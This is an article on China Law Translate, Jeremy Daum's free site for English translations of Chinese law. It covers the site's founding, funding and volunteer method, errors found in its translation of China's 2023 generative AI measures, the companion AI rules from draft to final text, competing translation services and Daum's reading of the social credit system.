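# China Law Translate: Jeremy Daum's English Translations of Chinese Law

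## What China Law Translate is, who founded it and who pays for it

China Law Translate is a free website that publishes English translations of Chinese laws, rules and draft legislation, with commentary on many of them. Jeremy Daum, a US-trained lawyer and now a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, founded it in 2013. Volunteers can translate or correct any text on the site, one sentence at a time. Journalists, academics, lawyers and officials outside China use it, and researchers who follow China's rules on the internet and artificial intelligence often start there.

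ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, lists the site as a home for original Chinese texts with crowd-sourced "unofficial English translations". In China Law & Policy's interview *Do We Still Need to Translate China’s Laws?* (2015), Daum joked that "China Law Translated" would be a better name, because the site also carried explanatory articles, annotations and a newsfeed. Some of its most visited pages at the time were translations of draft laws that other translators would probably have skipped, such as the domestic violence and counter-terrorism bills. Readers also came for the verdict on the activist Xu Zhiyong and for Daum's explanation of "picking quarrels", a poorly understood offence that the authorities have used to detain activists. By 2022 the site's subjects included labour, environmental and disability law, according to Kaiser Kuo in The China Project's *How China’s laws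 and social credit system actually work* (2022), the transcript of his Sinica Podcast interview with Daum.

Commercial services also translate Chinese law, but behind a paywall and mostly for clients who need business and transactional law. Daum's site leans towards public law, which governs how the state deals with people in areas such as criminal procedure, policing and administration. In 2015, about a fifth of its traffic came from an audience he had not planned for, people in China who used computers set to Chinese and read the laws in Chinese. Daum guessed that they came because other online versions often split a law over several pages, which made the text hard to search.

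### The kinds of document, and why only the Chinese text binds

Chinese legal documents have different ranks, which their English titles do not always make clear. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and regulators issue lower-ranking rules, often titled "measures" or "provisions". Most of China's AI rules are at this level, and most of them come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The best known are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The word "interim" misleads some English readers, but the measures have been binding on companies since 15 August 2023.

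The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution service) issue judicial interpretations to settle how officials should apply a law, and courts across the country follow them. Most are general documents in numbered articles, closer in form to a statute than to a judge's ruling in a particular case.

Chinese authorities publish drafts for public comment. These drafts are not binding, and the final text can differ. China's rules on human-like interactive AI services came out as a draft in December 2025 and became final in April 2026, so anyone who cited the draft in February as "China's law on AI companions" was describing a proposal. The first thing for a reader working in English to check is probably whether a page shows a draft or a final text.

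China Law Translate's English translations have no legal force. Chinese lawmakers adopt laws in Chinese, and Chinese courts and regulators apply the Chinese text. Even the English versions published by Chinese government bodies are only for reference. So a company that relied on a mistranslated clause could not hold a Chinese regulator to the English wording.

### Why Daum started it

In 2015 Daum said he created the site out of "pure selfishness", because he used the translations constantly himself. He also wanted to let experts, students and other interested people contribute without a big commitment, to make the work easier with software, and to give translators a place to argue about accuracy so that they could start to agree on standard English for legal terms that exist only in China.

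The timing had a lot to do with criminal procedure, Daum's own field. China had just revised its Criminal Procedure Law, which now had 290 articles. The Supreme People's Court added an interpretation of 548 articles, the Supreme People's Procuratorate added one of 708, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, added implementing regulations of 376, for a total of 1,922. A lawyer researching the questioning of suspects, for example, might need to check all four documents, because the court, the prosecutors and the police had each written up the law for their own officials. Daum said that people who could translate this material kept translating the same texts separately and rarely shared the results.

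Daum is the best source on his own motives, and the article counts are easy to check against the published texts. Seven years later he gave The China Project the same reason, that people were translating Chinese law without collaborating as well as they could. He also admitted that he had not realized how few people were able to do the work. His 2015 comment that he thought the site's translations matched the paid services for quality is weak evidence, because he was judging his own product. The setting was also friendly, since China Law & Policy disclosed that it took part in the translation project itself.

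The practical motive rests on a view that not everyone shares, that Chinese law is worth reading even if the Communist Party can override it whenever it likes. In the 2022 interview, Daum says the texts announce policy, so people who think Chinese law is just whatever the Party wants can read it to find out what the Party wants. China runs on five-year plans, and he finds that a patient reader can almost match each new regulation to an item in the plan.

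Daum's hardest case is Xinjiang, where by many reports the authorities detained hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million. When he first heard of the detentions, he checked the legal documents. He found "de-extremification" regulations that listed abnormally long beards among the signs of radicalism. The list was broad enough to cover anyone with religious leanings, but he found no legal basis for detaining them. He argues that the government had to respond because critics could say the detentions broke China's own law. It later revised the documents to justify detention, though Daum considers the justification inadequate.

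This seems right, but the example also counts against relying on the texts. Officials detained people on a huge scale before any published rule allowed it. Someone who had read only the regulations would have understood the policy's aim but would not have known about the detentions, which were the main way officials carried it out.

### Daum's career, and where he is now

Daum earned his law degree at Washington University in St. Louis in 2005 and worked as a managing translator in Kunming, in south-west China, from 2006 to 2008. From 2009 he was a senior research fellow at New York University's US-Asia Law Institute. These details come from his visiting professor profile, Peking University Law School's *Jeremy L. Daum* (2015), which still listed New York University as his employer in January 2015. Three months later, China Law & Policy reported that he was at Yale's China centre in Beijing.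 The date of the move is uncertain because the profile may have been out of date, but if it was roughly current, Daum started the site before he worked for Yale.

His research is mainly on criminal procedure, especially the protection of juveniles and mentally ill people in the criminal justice system. Much of his career has gone into legal exchange. He co-wrote a book for Chinese readers on US death penalty law, and he has lectured to a group of 300 or more Chinese prosecutors on how American plea bargaining works. (He told The China Project that he had trouble imagining American prosecutors sitting through a lecture on the Chinese system.)

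In the same interview, Daum described how China had rebuilt its legal treatment of children in three or four years through three statutes. The Law on the Protection of Minors covers what each part of society owes to children. The Law on Preventing Juvenile Delinquency deals with children's own misconduct. The Family Education Law extends to the home and sets out how parents should raise their children, and the first item it lists for them to teach includes love of the Party. Outside the field, people mostly know Daum for his writing on the social credit system.

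Many descriptions of Daum still put him in Beijing. That was correct in 2019, when re:publica's conference biography, *Jeremy Daum*, said so, but it was out of date by March 2024, when ChinaFile last updated a biography with the same claim. Daum left China as the pandemic was starting because he feared a travel shutdown would cut him off from his family in the United States. In early 2022 he was working from a home in Michigan, and Kuo presumed he would go back to China. In March 2025 The Wire China, a news magazine, reported that he had lived in China for many years before the pandemic and had since returned to the US. Nothing more recent gives his location.

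Lawfare's undated contributor page, *Jeremy Daum*, calls him Senior Research Scholar in Law and Senior Fellow at the Paul Tsai China Center. ChinaFile gives the same titles, and The Wire China also lists the fellowship. Yale Law School's faculty list for 2026–27 does not include him, but it does not cover research scholars in general, so his absence means little. His role on the site may have changed. China Law & Policy's *What’s the T on China’s Social Credit System?* (2018) calls him founder and chief editor, while the later biographies call him founder and contributing editor.

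### The Paul Tsai China Center

Paul Gewirtz, a constitutional lawyer who had led the Clinton administration's legal cooperation initiative with China, founded the centre in 1999 as the China Law Center. According to *Lecture Programs and Other Academic Opportunities*, part of Yale Law School's 2026–27 bulletin, the centre aims to help advance legal reform in China, contribute to US-China relations and improve American understanding of the country. Its staff work with Chinese universities, officials and civil society on subjects such as judicial reform and criminal justice. They also analyse US policy and run dialogues between former senior officials of the two countries.

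The centre's present name comes from a $30 million gift that Joseph Tsai made to Yale Law School in March 2016 in honour of his late father, Paul Tsai, who had taken two law degrees there. Yale Daily News reported that month that Joseph Tsai was executive vice chairman of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. This is probably relevant to readers who use Daum's work to understand how China regulates its technology companies, since Alibaba is one of the largest. The newspaper's report does not mention the translation site, and Tsai's job is not evidence that he influences what Daum translates or writes.

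It is unclear who directs the centre today. Brookings' profile *Paul Gewirtz* still names Gewirtz as director, but Yale's 2026–27 faculty list describes him as professor emeritus, and the bulletin's entry on the centre names no current director. He may have kept the post after retiring from his chair, or the Brookings page may be out of date.

### Who pays

Daum's post at Yale, the centre's income and the site's own funding are separate matters, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

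The centre's funding is the best documented. Gewirtz told Yale Daily News that before 2016 the centre had relied on alumni gifts, grants and support from the Law School. *US$10 Million Donation For The China Law Center Of Yale Law School* (2007) reported that one of those grants, from the Hewlett Foundation, a private American funder, provided $10 million over five years for general support. Tsai's $30 million came later.

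Daum presumably receives a salary for his post at Yale, but the published biographies do not say which fund it comes from or whether running the site is part of his job. It plausibly is, since he told The China Project that part of the mission of his work was to build mutual understanding between Chinese and American citizens and legal professionals, and ChinaFile's biography gives nearly the same purpose for the site. If so, Yale supports the site indirectly through his paid working hours. This is an inference from two similar sentences, and nobody at Yale seems to have said it publicly.

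There is almost no information about who funds the site itself. The 2015 interview covers its aims, software, volunteers and plans but mentions no grant, sponsor or donor. The site's early description of its work, reproduced by The Living Library, explains how to contribute a translation but also names no funder. Daum did describe help in kind. Volunteers gave their time, and frequent contributors could earn T-shirts. This spared the site most of the translation fees that he thought put other institutions off. He also offered to post finished translations from outside groups under their own name or logo. None of these accounts shows whether Daum, Yale or an outside donor pays for hosting and software.

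The centre's millions support a programme of research, teaching and diplomacy, and no published figure shows any of that money going to the site, which could run on very little. Other sites in the field publish more about their backers. For example, China Justice Observer, which also covers Chinese law in English, names its sponsor, an academy at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, and two partners, one of them a legal translation business.

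## How the translations are made and how good they are

China Law Translate works a little like Wikipedia. Its software divides each document into single sentences. Daum told China Law & Policy in 2015 that a volunteer opens a page, switches on the translation mode, clicks on a sentence and types in new wording. Once the volunteer approves the change, everyone who visits the page sees it. Daum did not mention an editor who checks changes first, but the software keeps a history of every sentence and can restore an earlier version if someone vandalizes the page.

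Pages can go online unfinished, with untranslated sentences left in Chinese. The site's early instructions, which The Living Library reproduced, warned readers to expect gaps and some clumsy English. Colleagues often told Daum that they would love to help if they had time. He advised them to look up a clause they already needed and, if it was still in Chinese, translate it for the next person.

This makes it easy to help, but a legal term needs the same English each time it appears, and someone who fixes one sentence in Article 19 may not have read Article 2. Daum wanted contributors to use the comments to agree on terms, and in 2015 a tool called Factlink also let readers attach notes to particular passages. For complete translations donated by outside groups, he said he would probably also post a PDF of the original translation, so that nobody would blame the donor for later edits.

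### Who does the translating

In 2015 volunteers could translate without an account. Those who logged in got credit in the edit history, and regulars could earn points and badges, but Daum said most people seemed to prefer anonymity. In 2022 he told The China Project that anybody who "logs on" could translate. This suggests that the site had started to require an account, though he may only have meant anybody who visits.

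The site's reputation as a crowd-sourced project is only partly deserved. In 2015 about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. Probably even fewer had translated anything, since Daum also recommended the panel for comparing the English with the Chinese. When Kaiser Kuo asked him in 2022 how many people had contributed, Daum gave no number. He said there had not been many consistent translators, though some people had joined for a while and worked on a few documents. He also said that getting the terms right takes an understanding of both Chinese and American law.

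It is unclear who does most of the work now, because the site's pages contain little information about it. My best guess, though a weak one, is Daum and a handful of others.

The page for the 2023 generative AI measures, for example, has the byline "China Law Translate" and names no translator, according to the March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures*. The regulator posted the Chinese text at 3 p.m. on 13 July 2023, and the site's page has the same date. A translation that fast seems more likely to come from one or two experienced people, who already had the site's translation of the April draft to work from, than from a crowd adding sentences when they have time. But the date may only show when the page went up, perhaps with parts still in Chinese. Daum did say in 2022 that he had never intended the site to take up so much of his time.

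### What the site puts on a page

The site translates drafts as well as final rules, so it can show readers what changed between them. On the generative AI page, two links above the translation lead to a chart comparing the final rules with the draft and to an overview of the main changes. This keeps the commentary close to the translation but separate from it. A short header gives the date of issue, the issuing bodies and the address of the Chinese original, so readers can check both the translation and the commentary against the Chinese.

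The comparison chart is particularly useful for this document because the rules changed a lot in three months. Cai (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, compared the two Chinese versions for the law firm Zhong Lun and concluded that the final text imposed more restrained obligations and did more to encourage the industry. Someone who had read only the April draft in English would have thought the final rules were stricter than they were.

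Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) consulted China Law Translate's version of the April draft while editing their own translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which Stanford's DigiChina project published. This is mild evidence that the site's translation is good, though translators also consult versions they disagree with.

### The generative AI measures in three English versions

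When China Law & Policy asked Daum how he guaranteed accuracy, he laughed and said he didn't. He said the site did its best and any reader could correct a mistake. He added that he usually found at least one typo when he read through a translation.

Readers do not always make those corrections. The first sentence of the translated generative AI measures is missing the "to" in "so as to promote", and the error was still there in March 2026, more than two and a half years after publication. The editing tool may no longer have been open to the public, however.

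A typo like this does no harm, so a fairer test is whether the English imposes the same duties on companies as the Chinese. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the site's full translation in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is a separate unofficial translation. A third English version is a printout of the regulator's web page, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), made in April 2024, almost certainly with a browser's automatic translation. All three can be checked against the Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

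Most differences in how the title is translated are stylistic. The Chinese word *guanli* can be "management" or "administration", and *zanxing* can be "interim" or "tentative". The site uses "Interim Measures for the Management", while the version published by the subscription service China Law & Practice (Mok, 2023) is titled *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. "Tentative" is perhaps more likely to make a reader think the rules are optional, but neither title changes what a company has to do.

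*Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions* (Cai and Zhu, 2023) uses "provisions" where the others have "measures". This could send a reader looking for the wrong document, because "provisions" usually translates a different Chinese word, *guiding*, which appears in the titles of other CAC rules. The site itself is inconsistent in translating *guanli*, which appears in the Chinese titles of two earlier sets of rules cited in Articles 12 and 17 of the measures. It uses "Administration" in one title and "Management" in the other.

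Article 8 shows how one word can change a duty. It concerns data annotation, which means labeling the examples that developers use to train a model. The Chinese text applies whenever a provider annotates data while developing generative AI. The provider must write clear and workable rules for annotation, assess its quality, check a sample for accuracy, and train and supervise the staff.

The site's translation of Article 8 begins "When manual tagging is conducted". "Tagging" is a reasonable choice and helps distinguish this duty from the Article 12 duty to label AI-generated images and video. But the Chinese has no word for "manual", and a company that used software to label its data could read the English and conclude that Article 8 did not apply to it. The word may be left over from the translation of the draft, since it is easy to miss a small change when updating an existing text.

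Digital Policy Alert and the machine version both have "data annotation" without "manual". In the Chinese and in the site's English, the training must raise the staff's awareness of the need to obey the law. Digital Policy Alert mentions the training but leaves out that purpose.

There are larger differences elsewhere in the measures:

| Article | Meaning of the Chinese | China Law Translate | Digital Policy Alert | Machine version |
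|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Do not generate content that laws and regulations prohibit | Lists the content but omits "do not generate" | Bans the listed content but omits the link to existing legal prohibitions | Bans incitement and similar acts, without "generate" |
| 6 | Promote the sharing of computing power | Has "algorithm resources" | Correct | Correct |
| 11, second paragraph | Handle people's requests to see, correct or delete their data | Correct | Missing | Correct |
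| 14, second paragraph | Act against users who break the law through the service | Correct | Missing | Correct |
| 19 | Explain the size of the training data to inspectors, among other things | Has "models" instead of size | Correct | Correct |

The site's error in Article 19 is probably the most misleading. An English reader would think that this item lets inspectors ask a company to explain its models, and would not learn that they can ask how much training data it used. The Chinese words for "scale" and "model" share a character, which may explain the error. The gap in Article 4 is less likely to mislead because the English sentence plainly lacks a verb, and most readers would guess that the listed content is forbidden. The mistake in Article 6 matters to anyone studying China's plans for computing power, although the article only states policy and imposes no duty on companies.

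Digital Policy Alert's omissions are arguably worse, because its English leaves out two whole duties and gives no sign that anything is missing. The three versions agree in substance on Article 17, which requires security assessments and algorithm filings for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people.

AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes, tables and similar material. A copying error could therefore explain the missing words in Article 4, but it would not easily explain "manual" or "models". China Law Translate may also have corrected its page since AGORA copied it.

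One document cannot give an error rate for the whole site. These measures were new, technical and in demand, and the site seems to have translated them very quickly. Its translation of a criminal procedure text, in Daum's own field, might be much better, and its translation of an obscure regulation that nobody revisited might be worse. To estimate the error rate, bilingual lawyers would need to grade a random sample of pages from different years and subjects without knowing who translated them. No such study seems to exist. The comparison shows that a lawyer or researcher should check the Chinese before relying on a single word, even on one of the site's more prominent pages.

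### Plainer English and machine translation

Some commercial translators object to the style of scholarly translation. CBL's *User Centered Translation*, a web page from a company that sells translations of Chinese regulatory documents, argues for words that business readers already know. CBL prefers "regulatory agency" to "management organs" and "corporation" to "company limited". It also condenses rhetoric, which it estimates makes up 20% to 30% of a typical guidance document.

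The page is marketing and was not written very carefully. It describes the Song dynasty poet Su Dongpo as a Ming official, and it mentions reading tests but gives no usable data from them. Still, the site's version of the generative AI measures gives the complaint some support. It calls the CAC the "state internet information department" in Article 20 and the "Cybersecurity Administration" at the end, and never uses the agency's normal English name, "Cyberspace Administration of China". Digital Policy Alert uses that name in Article 20, which is much more helpful.

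The case for literal translation is stronger when the alternative is cutting rhetoric. Daum reads Chinese law partly for what it reveals about policy, and a translator who trims the slogans may remove that evidence. Article 4, for example, requires companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values", a phrase that looks like padding to an outsider. Literal wording also helps researchers recognize the same phrase in several documents. CBL accepts part of this, since it recommends linking to the fuller text.

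Machine translation is a more serious challenge, because it is fast and nearly free. The 2024 printout was right in all three places where the site had "manual", "models" and "algorithm resources". Its faults included a stray "Serve." at the end of Article 10 and "make" where the Chinese heading has "order". More importantly, it switched between "shall" and "should" for the same Chinese word, *yingdang*, which here creates an obligation. In Article 15, this made a binding duty to set up a complaints system sound like advice.

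*Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) compares how human translators and GPT-4 translated expressions of obligation, permission or certainty in 50 Hong Kong judgments. GPT-4 generally followed the norms of legal translation but changed the meaning or force of these expressions more often than the human translators did.

*Lexical Diversity and Syntactic Complexity in AI-Translated Legislative Texts*, by Chen and Hong (September 2025), is the test closest to the site's own work. It compared official English translations of twenty Chinese laws with versions by ChatGPT 4o and DeepL Pro. Chen and Hong concluded that the machine translations still had less varied vocabulary and less complex sentences overall than the human ones. These measures are little guide to accuracy. Varied vocabulary can even be a fault in a statute,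 because readers may look for a difference in meaning when two words are used for the same thing.

Xuan and Kit (2025), in *TransLaw*, tested translation in conditions closer to professional practice, though from English into Chinese. They had 13 language models translate judgments of Hong Kong's highest court, first alone and then in a system that divided up the work. One agent looked up terms in an official legal glossary, another translated, and four more checked the meaning, terminology, citations and style. GPT-4o's average score on two automatic measures rose from 72.65 to 88.45. Ten certified legal translators also found gains in accuracy, but the system's style remained less natural than that of human experts.

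All three studies used models well behind the best available by late 2026, so they probably understate how good machine translation now is. None compared a current model with China Law Translate. A good current model is unlikely to still make the mistakes in Articles 8 and 19, and even readers who don't know Chinese can now easily check a doubtful clause against the original. But a machine translation of a single page doesn't show that the document replaced a draft, or which changes mattered. The site's charts and commentary show both, because someone has followed the rules from one version to the next.

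## Who relies on it for Chinese technology and AI law

No current readership figures for China Law Translate seem to be public, so the main evidence of who uses it is the credit other people give it. This misses some readers, such as lawyers who read a page there and then cite only the Chinese original. Credit also shows little about quality, since people may cite a translation simply because it is free and easy to find.

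### Databases and archives

AGORA's entry for the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 generative AI measures credits China Law Translate and links to its page. But AGORA uses translations from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a proposal by Chinese academics, and *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), a policy document from the Communist Party and the State Council.

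CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, which maintains AGORA, so AGORA would naturally use CSET's translations where they exist. For China's best-known AI rules, it used China Law Translate's. This is a modest endorsement, and it may only mean that CSET had no translations of its own.

Nobody seems to have published a count of AGORA's Chinese documents by translator. The count would be easy to make if every entry names its translator, as these three do. But it would cover a dataset that leans towards recent US law and policy and still lacks many documents that belong in it, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*.

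The Australian National University keeps a PDF of the site's translation of the same Cyberspace Administration of China measures and lists China Law Translate as the author. The university's record lists the access date as 28 July 2023, about two weeks after the rules came out. If the PDF has the same mistakes as AGORA's copy, such as "models" in Article 19, they were in the site's translation before AGORA copied it.

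### Journalists, rights groups and officials

Some readers use the site to find out that a document exists. In February 2026, *China's Next Cyber Crackdown*, an edition of Foreign Policy's weekly China Brief, credited the site with drawing attention to a draft cybercrime law. The credit began "As ever", which suggests regular use. The column also called the site Yale University's project, a stronger claim than the public evidence about Yale's role supports.

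The advocacy group Human Rights in China referred readers of its 21 July newsletter to the site's translation of regulations on how government bodies share data (HRIC, 2026). ChinaFile's entry on the site lists the Foreign NGO Law among its keywords, so foreign charities that work in China are probably among the intended users.

The evidence that legislatures rely on the site is weaker. China Law & Policy wrote in 2015 that the US Congress, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had all cited it, but did not identify the documents. In the same interview, Daum said only that the media and "various governments" found the translations useful. The claim about Congress is plausible because the Congressional-Executive Commission on China publishes long annual reports on Chinese law, but confirming it would require a specific document that cites the site.

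About a fifth of the site's traffic in 2015 came from people in China who read the Chinese text there, despite slow loading from behind the country's internet firewall. Their visits are evidence that the site was a convenient archive, but not that its English translations were good. There is no later figure, so it is unclear whether they still visit.

### The companion AI measures, from draft to final text

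Issue 341 of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, links to China Law Translate's translation of draft measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the draft on 27 December 2025 and accepted public comments until 25 January.

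Ding thought Chinese companies could resist their government and that the draft would show it. His main example was Article 15, which barred companies from training models on users' conversations or sensitive personal information without "separate consent", unless another law allowed it. Under the existing national standard, a company could turn on such training by default as long as users could reach the off switch within four clicks. Separate consent would require companies to ask each user specifically about training, and many users would presumably refuse.

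Ding had translated a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, who expected AI companies to object together and the final text to change considerably. Ding himself expected a later version to weaken the draft's requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values", because he thought it would be very hard to enforce. The CAC had already softened the training-data rules in its 2023 generative AI measures between the draft and the final text.

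The newsletter's English version of Article 15 matches the Chinese. But Ding placed the training-data rule in Article 6, when it is in Article 10 of the Chinese text. Article 6 encourages companies to find new uses for the technology, in areas such as culture and companionship for older people, and to build an "ecosystem" of applications in line with core socialist values. The shared phrase probably caused the mix-up. The site probably didn't misnumber its translation, since Article 15 has the right number.

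The CAC and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, in force from 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) has a full English translation, on a blog that Ding says is by an analyst at a big Chinese technology company. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated the Cyberspace Administration of China's final text into Japanese. The two versions differ here and there. For example, Article 8 prohibits "emotional" manipulation in the English and "psychological" manipulation in the Japanese. They agree on everything in this table:

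| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data | Separate consent for all conversation data and sensitive personal information (Article 15) | Separate consent only for conversation data that is sensitive personal information (Article 16) |
| Values in training data | Datasets must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture (Article 10) | Data must have lawful sources and fit the law and core socialist values (Article 11) |
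| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent (Article 12) | No virtual relatives or partners for any minor; parental consent for other companion services under 14 (Article 14) |
| A user who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | The company must intervene and make the same contact, but no human has to take over (Article 13) |
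| Older users | No imitating their relatives (Article 13) | Guidance and risk warnings instead (Article 15) |
| Penalties | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension (Article 29) | Also fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a user's life or health suffers (Article 30) |

Chen He's forecast was largely right. The consent rule now covers only sensitive personal information, which in Chinese privacy law includes health, religious belief and finances. A company no longer needs separate consent under these measures to train on a chat about films. But people tell companion bots a lot about their health and private lives, so the narrower rule may still cover much of the data companies want to use.

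Ding's own prediction was less accurate. Overall, the changes from the draft look more like minor cleanup than a weakening of the rules. The final text drops the reference to traditional culture and no longer requires companies to be able to trace where their training data came from. But the data must still fit core socialist values, and the final measures add a ban on generating content that goes against those values.

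Because the article number is wrong, anyone who tested the prediction by comparing Article 6 in the two texts would find that core socialist values had disappeared from it and conclude that Ding was right.

It is unclear whether companies caused the changes. They would have wanted the narrower consent rule and the narrower scope, which now covers only "sustained" emotional interaction and excludes customer service and work assistants that do not involve it. In January, lawyers at Han Kun, a Chinese firm, had pointed out that the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft depended on the phrase "emotional interaction", which perhaps needed a clearer definition. But the same revision also introduced fines and banned a whole type of product for minors. HRIC reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their custom companion features after the rules took effect.

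The site's translation let Ding discuss the draft in English while the rules could still change. By the summer, the same translation would have misled anyone who took it for current law, because the final text was different. Article 15, for example, had become a rule about older users.

### How mistakes spread

A writer can cite the site without reading the translation carefully. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Drafts Rules for Emotionally Interactive AI* (2026), a news brief on a technology vendor's website, cites the site for the companion AI draft but dates the draft to early April 2026 and treats the consultation as open, though it had closed in January. The brief may have confused the draft with one on virtual avatars that the CAC published on 3 April. It also warned readers that the companion AI rules were not final, but they were final by 10 April.

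The law firm DLA Piper also makes a mistake in *Artificial Intelligence in China*, its guide to the country's current rules. The guide correctly reports that the final measures ban virtual partners for minors, but it also says companies must assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, a duty that was in Article 11 of the draft. The less demanding final text calls for companies to identify safety risks and to act when they find extreme emotions or signs of addiction. DLA Piper does not cite China Law Translate for this, so the mistake is probably its own.

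Summaries can add mistakes as well. Longterm Wiki's summary of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 generative AI measures lists a requirement that users verify their real names, but the translation below it contains no such rule. China's separate rules on deep synthesis, which cover deepfakes and similar content, do have one. AGORA's entry for the same generative AI measures gives July 2024 as the date they were proposed, a year after they were enacted.

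Errors in the translation itself are harder to notice, because every later copy repeats them. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about AI policy by first searching AGORA's texts. Its developers divided 947 documents into 7,893 passages and generated questions from their text and metadata. They then trained the system to prefer the better answer in each pair, using pairs of answers to 2,000 questions.

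The 947 documents probably include the 2023 measures. If so, someone who asks what Chinese inspectors can make a company explain could be told about its "models" and not about the size of its training data. The developers' tests would probably miss this, because the questions come from the same English text that contains the error. A researcher who checked the answer against AGORA and the site would find that all three agreed, because they all depend on one translator's choice of word.

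The remedy is another translation made independently from the Chinese text. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the companion measures was useful for this reason, though few English readers would think to look for it.

### The alternatives

The Chinese government translates some of its own law. The Law Library of Congress's *Translation of National Legislation into English* (2012) reported that most official English versions of national legislation came from two bodies, one under the national legislature's Standing Committee and one under the State Council. Most of China's AI rules rank below national legislation and are probably less likely to be officially translated, which may explain much of China Law Translate's importance for AI law.

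CSET is the strongest free alternative for AI documents, and its method is easier to inspect. For the scholars' draft AI law, CSET named the editor, Ben Murphy, and the outside firm that translated it. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, its translation of a draft regulation on ethics reviews, links to an archived copy of the Chinese and has notes on difficult terms. CSET explains in one note that the phrase it translates as "within the People's Republic of China" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. China Law Translate handled the same problem in the generative AI measures by adding "[mainland]", which is quicker to read but gives no explanation.

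CSET's care seems to make it slower. Its translation of the scholars' draft appeared on 2 May 2024, about seven weeks after the Chinese text, while China Law Translate seems to have been much faster with the 2023 generative AI measures. This is weak evidence, since it compares only one document from each. CSET tells readers of the ethics draft that a final version came out in April 2026 and that a translation is in progress. A similar notice might have helped readers who mistook the companion AI draft for current law.

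Other free services cover different material. DigiChina, at Stanford, publishes translations and analysis on digital policy, including data transfers, semiconductors and China's digital currency. Interpret: China translates speeches and articles as well as policy documents, which it chooses by set criteria, such as who wrote them. It is run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and has funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. NPC Observer follows the national legislature, so it is useful for bills and laws but much less useful for the CAC's measures.

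The paid services cover more ground for business lawyers. China Law & Practice advertises more than 3,000 essential documents, including translations of key laws. Its coverage of the companion AI draft, Mok's (2026) *Tentative Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction Services Using Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 16 January, nine days before comments closed, but non-subscribers can see little more than the title, the date and a line about security assessments. East View's *LawInfoChina* advertises a database of laws, court cases and tax treaties, with translations by an institute at Peking University. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* is partly free. It offers the official English version of a law free where one exists. Otherwise, it offers the Chinese text and an English summary free and charges for the translation.

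Geopolitechs is closer to China Law Translate in cost and purpose, and its translation of the final companion measures is very useful. But Article 23 still has the Chinese word for "key" in an English sentence, so probably no one edited the translation thoroughly.

The site is better described as "one of the main free sources" for Chinese AI law in English than as the "primary English source", because its role varies by document. It has a good claim to be the main English source for the 2023 generative AI measures, which AGORA and the Australian National University both took from it, and Ding's newsletter shows that it was useful for the companion AI draft. For the scholars' draft law and the ethics rules, AGORA's entries and CSET's own catalogue point to CSET. "Primary source" is also misleading for any translation, since lawyers and historians use the term for the original text, which here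 is in Chinese.

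## Daum's reading of the social credit system, checked against later research

China's social credit system is a group of government programmes that record and share how far businesses and people comply with the law. Most people outside China have heard of a different version, in which the state watches everything a person does and turns it into a single score. CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, called this picture "quite far from reality", but the US vice president, Mike Pence, had given a similar description in 2018, when he called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

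Jeremy Daum had been translating the underlying documents for China Law Translate, and he thought the story about the social credit system was wrong. He has made specific claims about the system since 2018. Other researchers have also studied it, in one city by observing communities and interviewing residents, so the claims he based on legal texts can be checked against their findings.

### What Daum found in the documents

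Daum first looked into social credit because he suspected that officials were using it to punish people without going through the courts, but he concluded that they weren't. In *Social Credit Overview Podcast* (2018), he divided the system into three parts: financial credit reporting, which the central bank oversees; regulators' blacklists of people and companies that break their rules; and moral education, meaning campaigns to promote honesty.

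The system's real force comes from its blacklists. Every citizen and company has one identification number, so a record follows them. Daum told China Law & Policy that food companies used to escape a bad record by reincorporating under a new name. Each regulator lists serious violators in its own field, and agencies sign agreements to restrict the people and companies on one another's lists. A company blacklisted for selling tainted food might have trouble getting a licence to trade securities.

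The travel bans reported in many news stories come mostly from the courts' list of people who can obey a judgment but refuse to. In *Untrustworthy*, an essay for a European University Institute forum, Daum wrote that no higher-level document on social credit mentions a score. Most of the information, such as permits and penalties, was already in government files. The main change was that agencies shared it.

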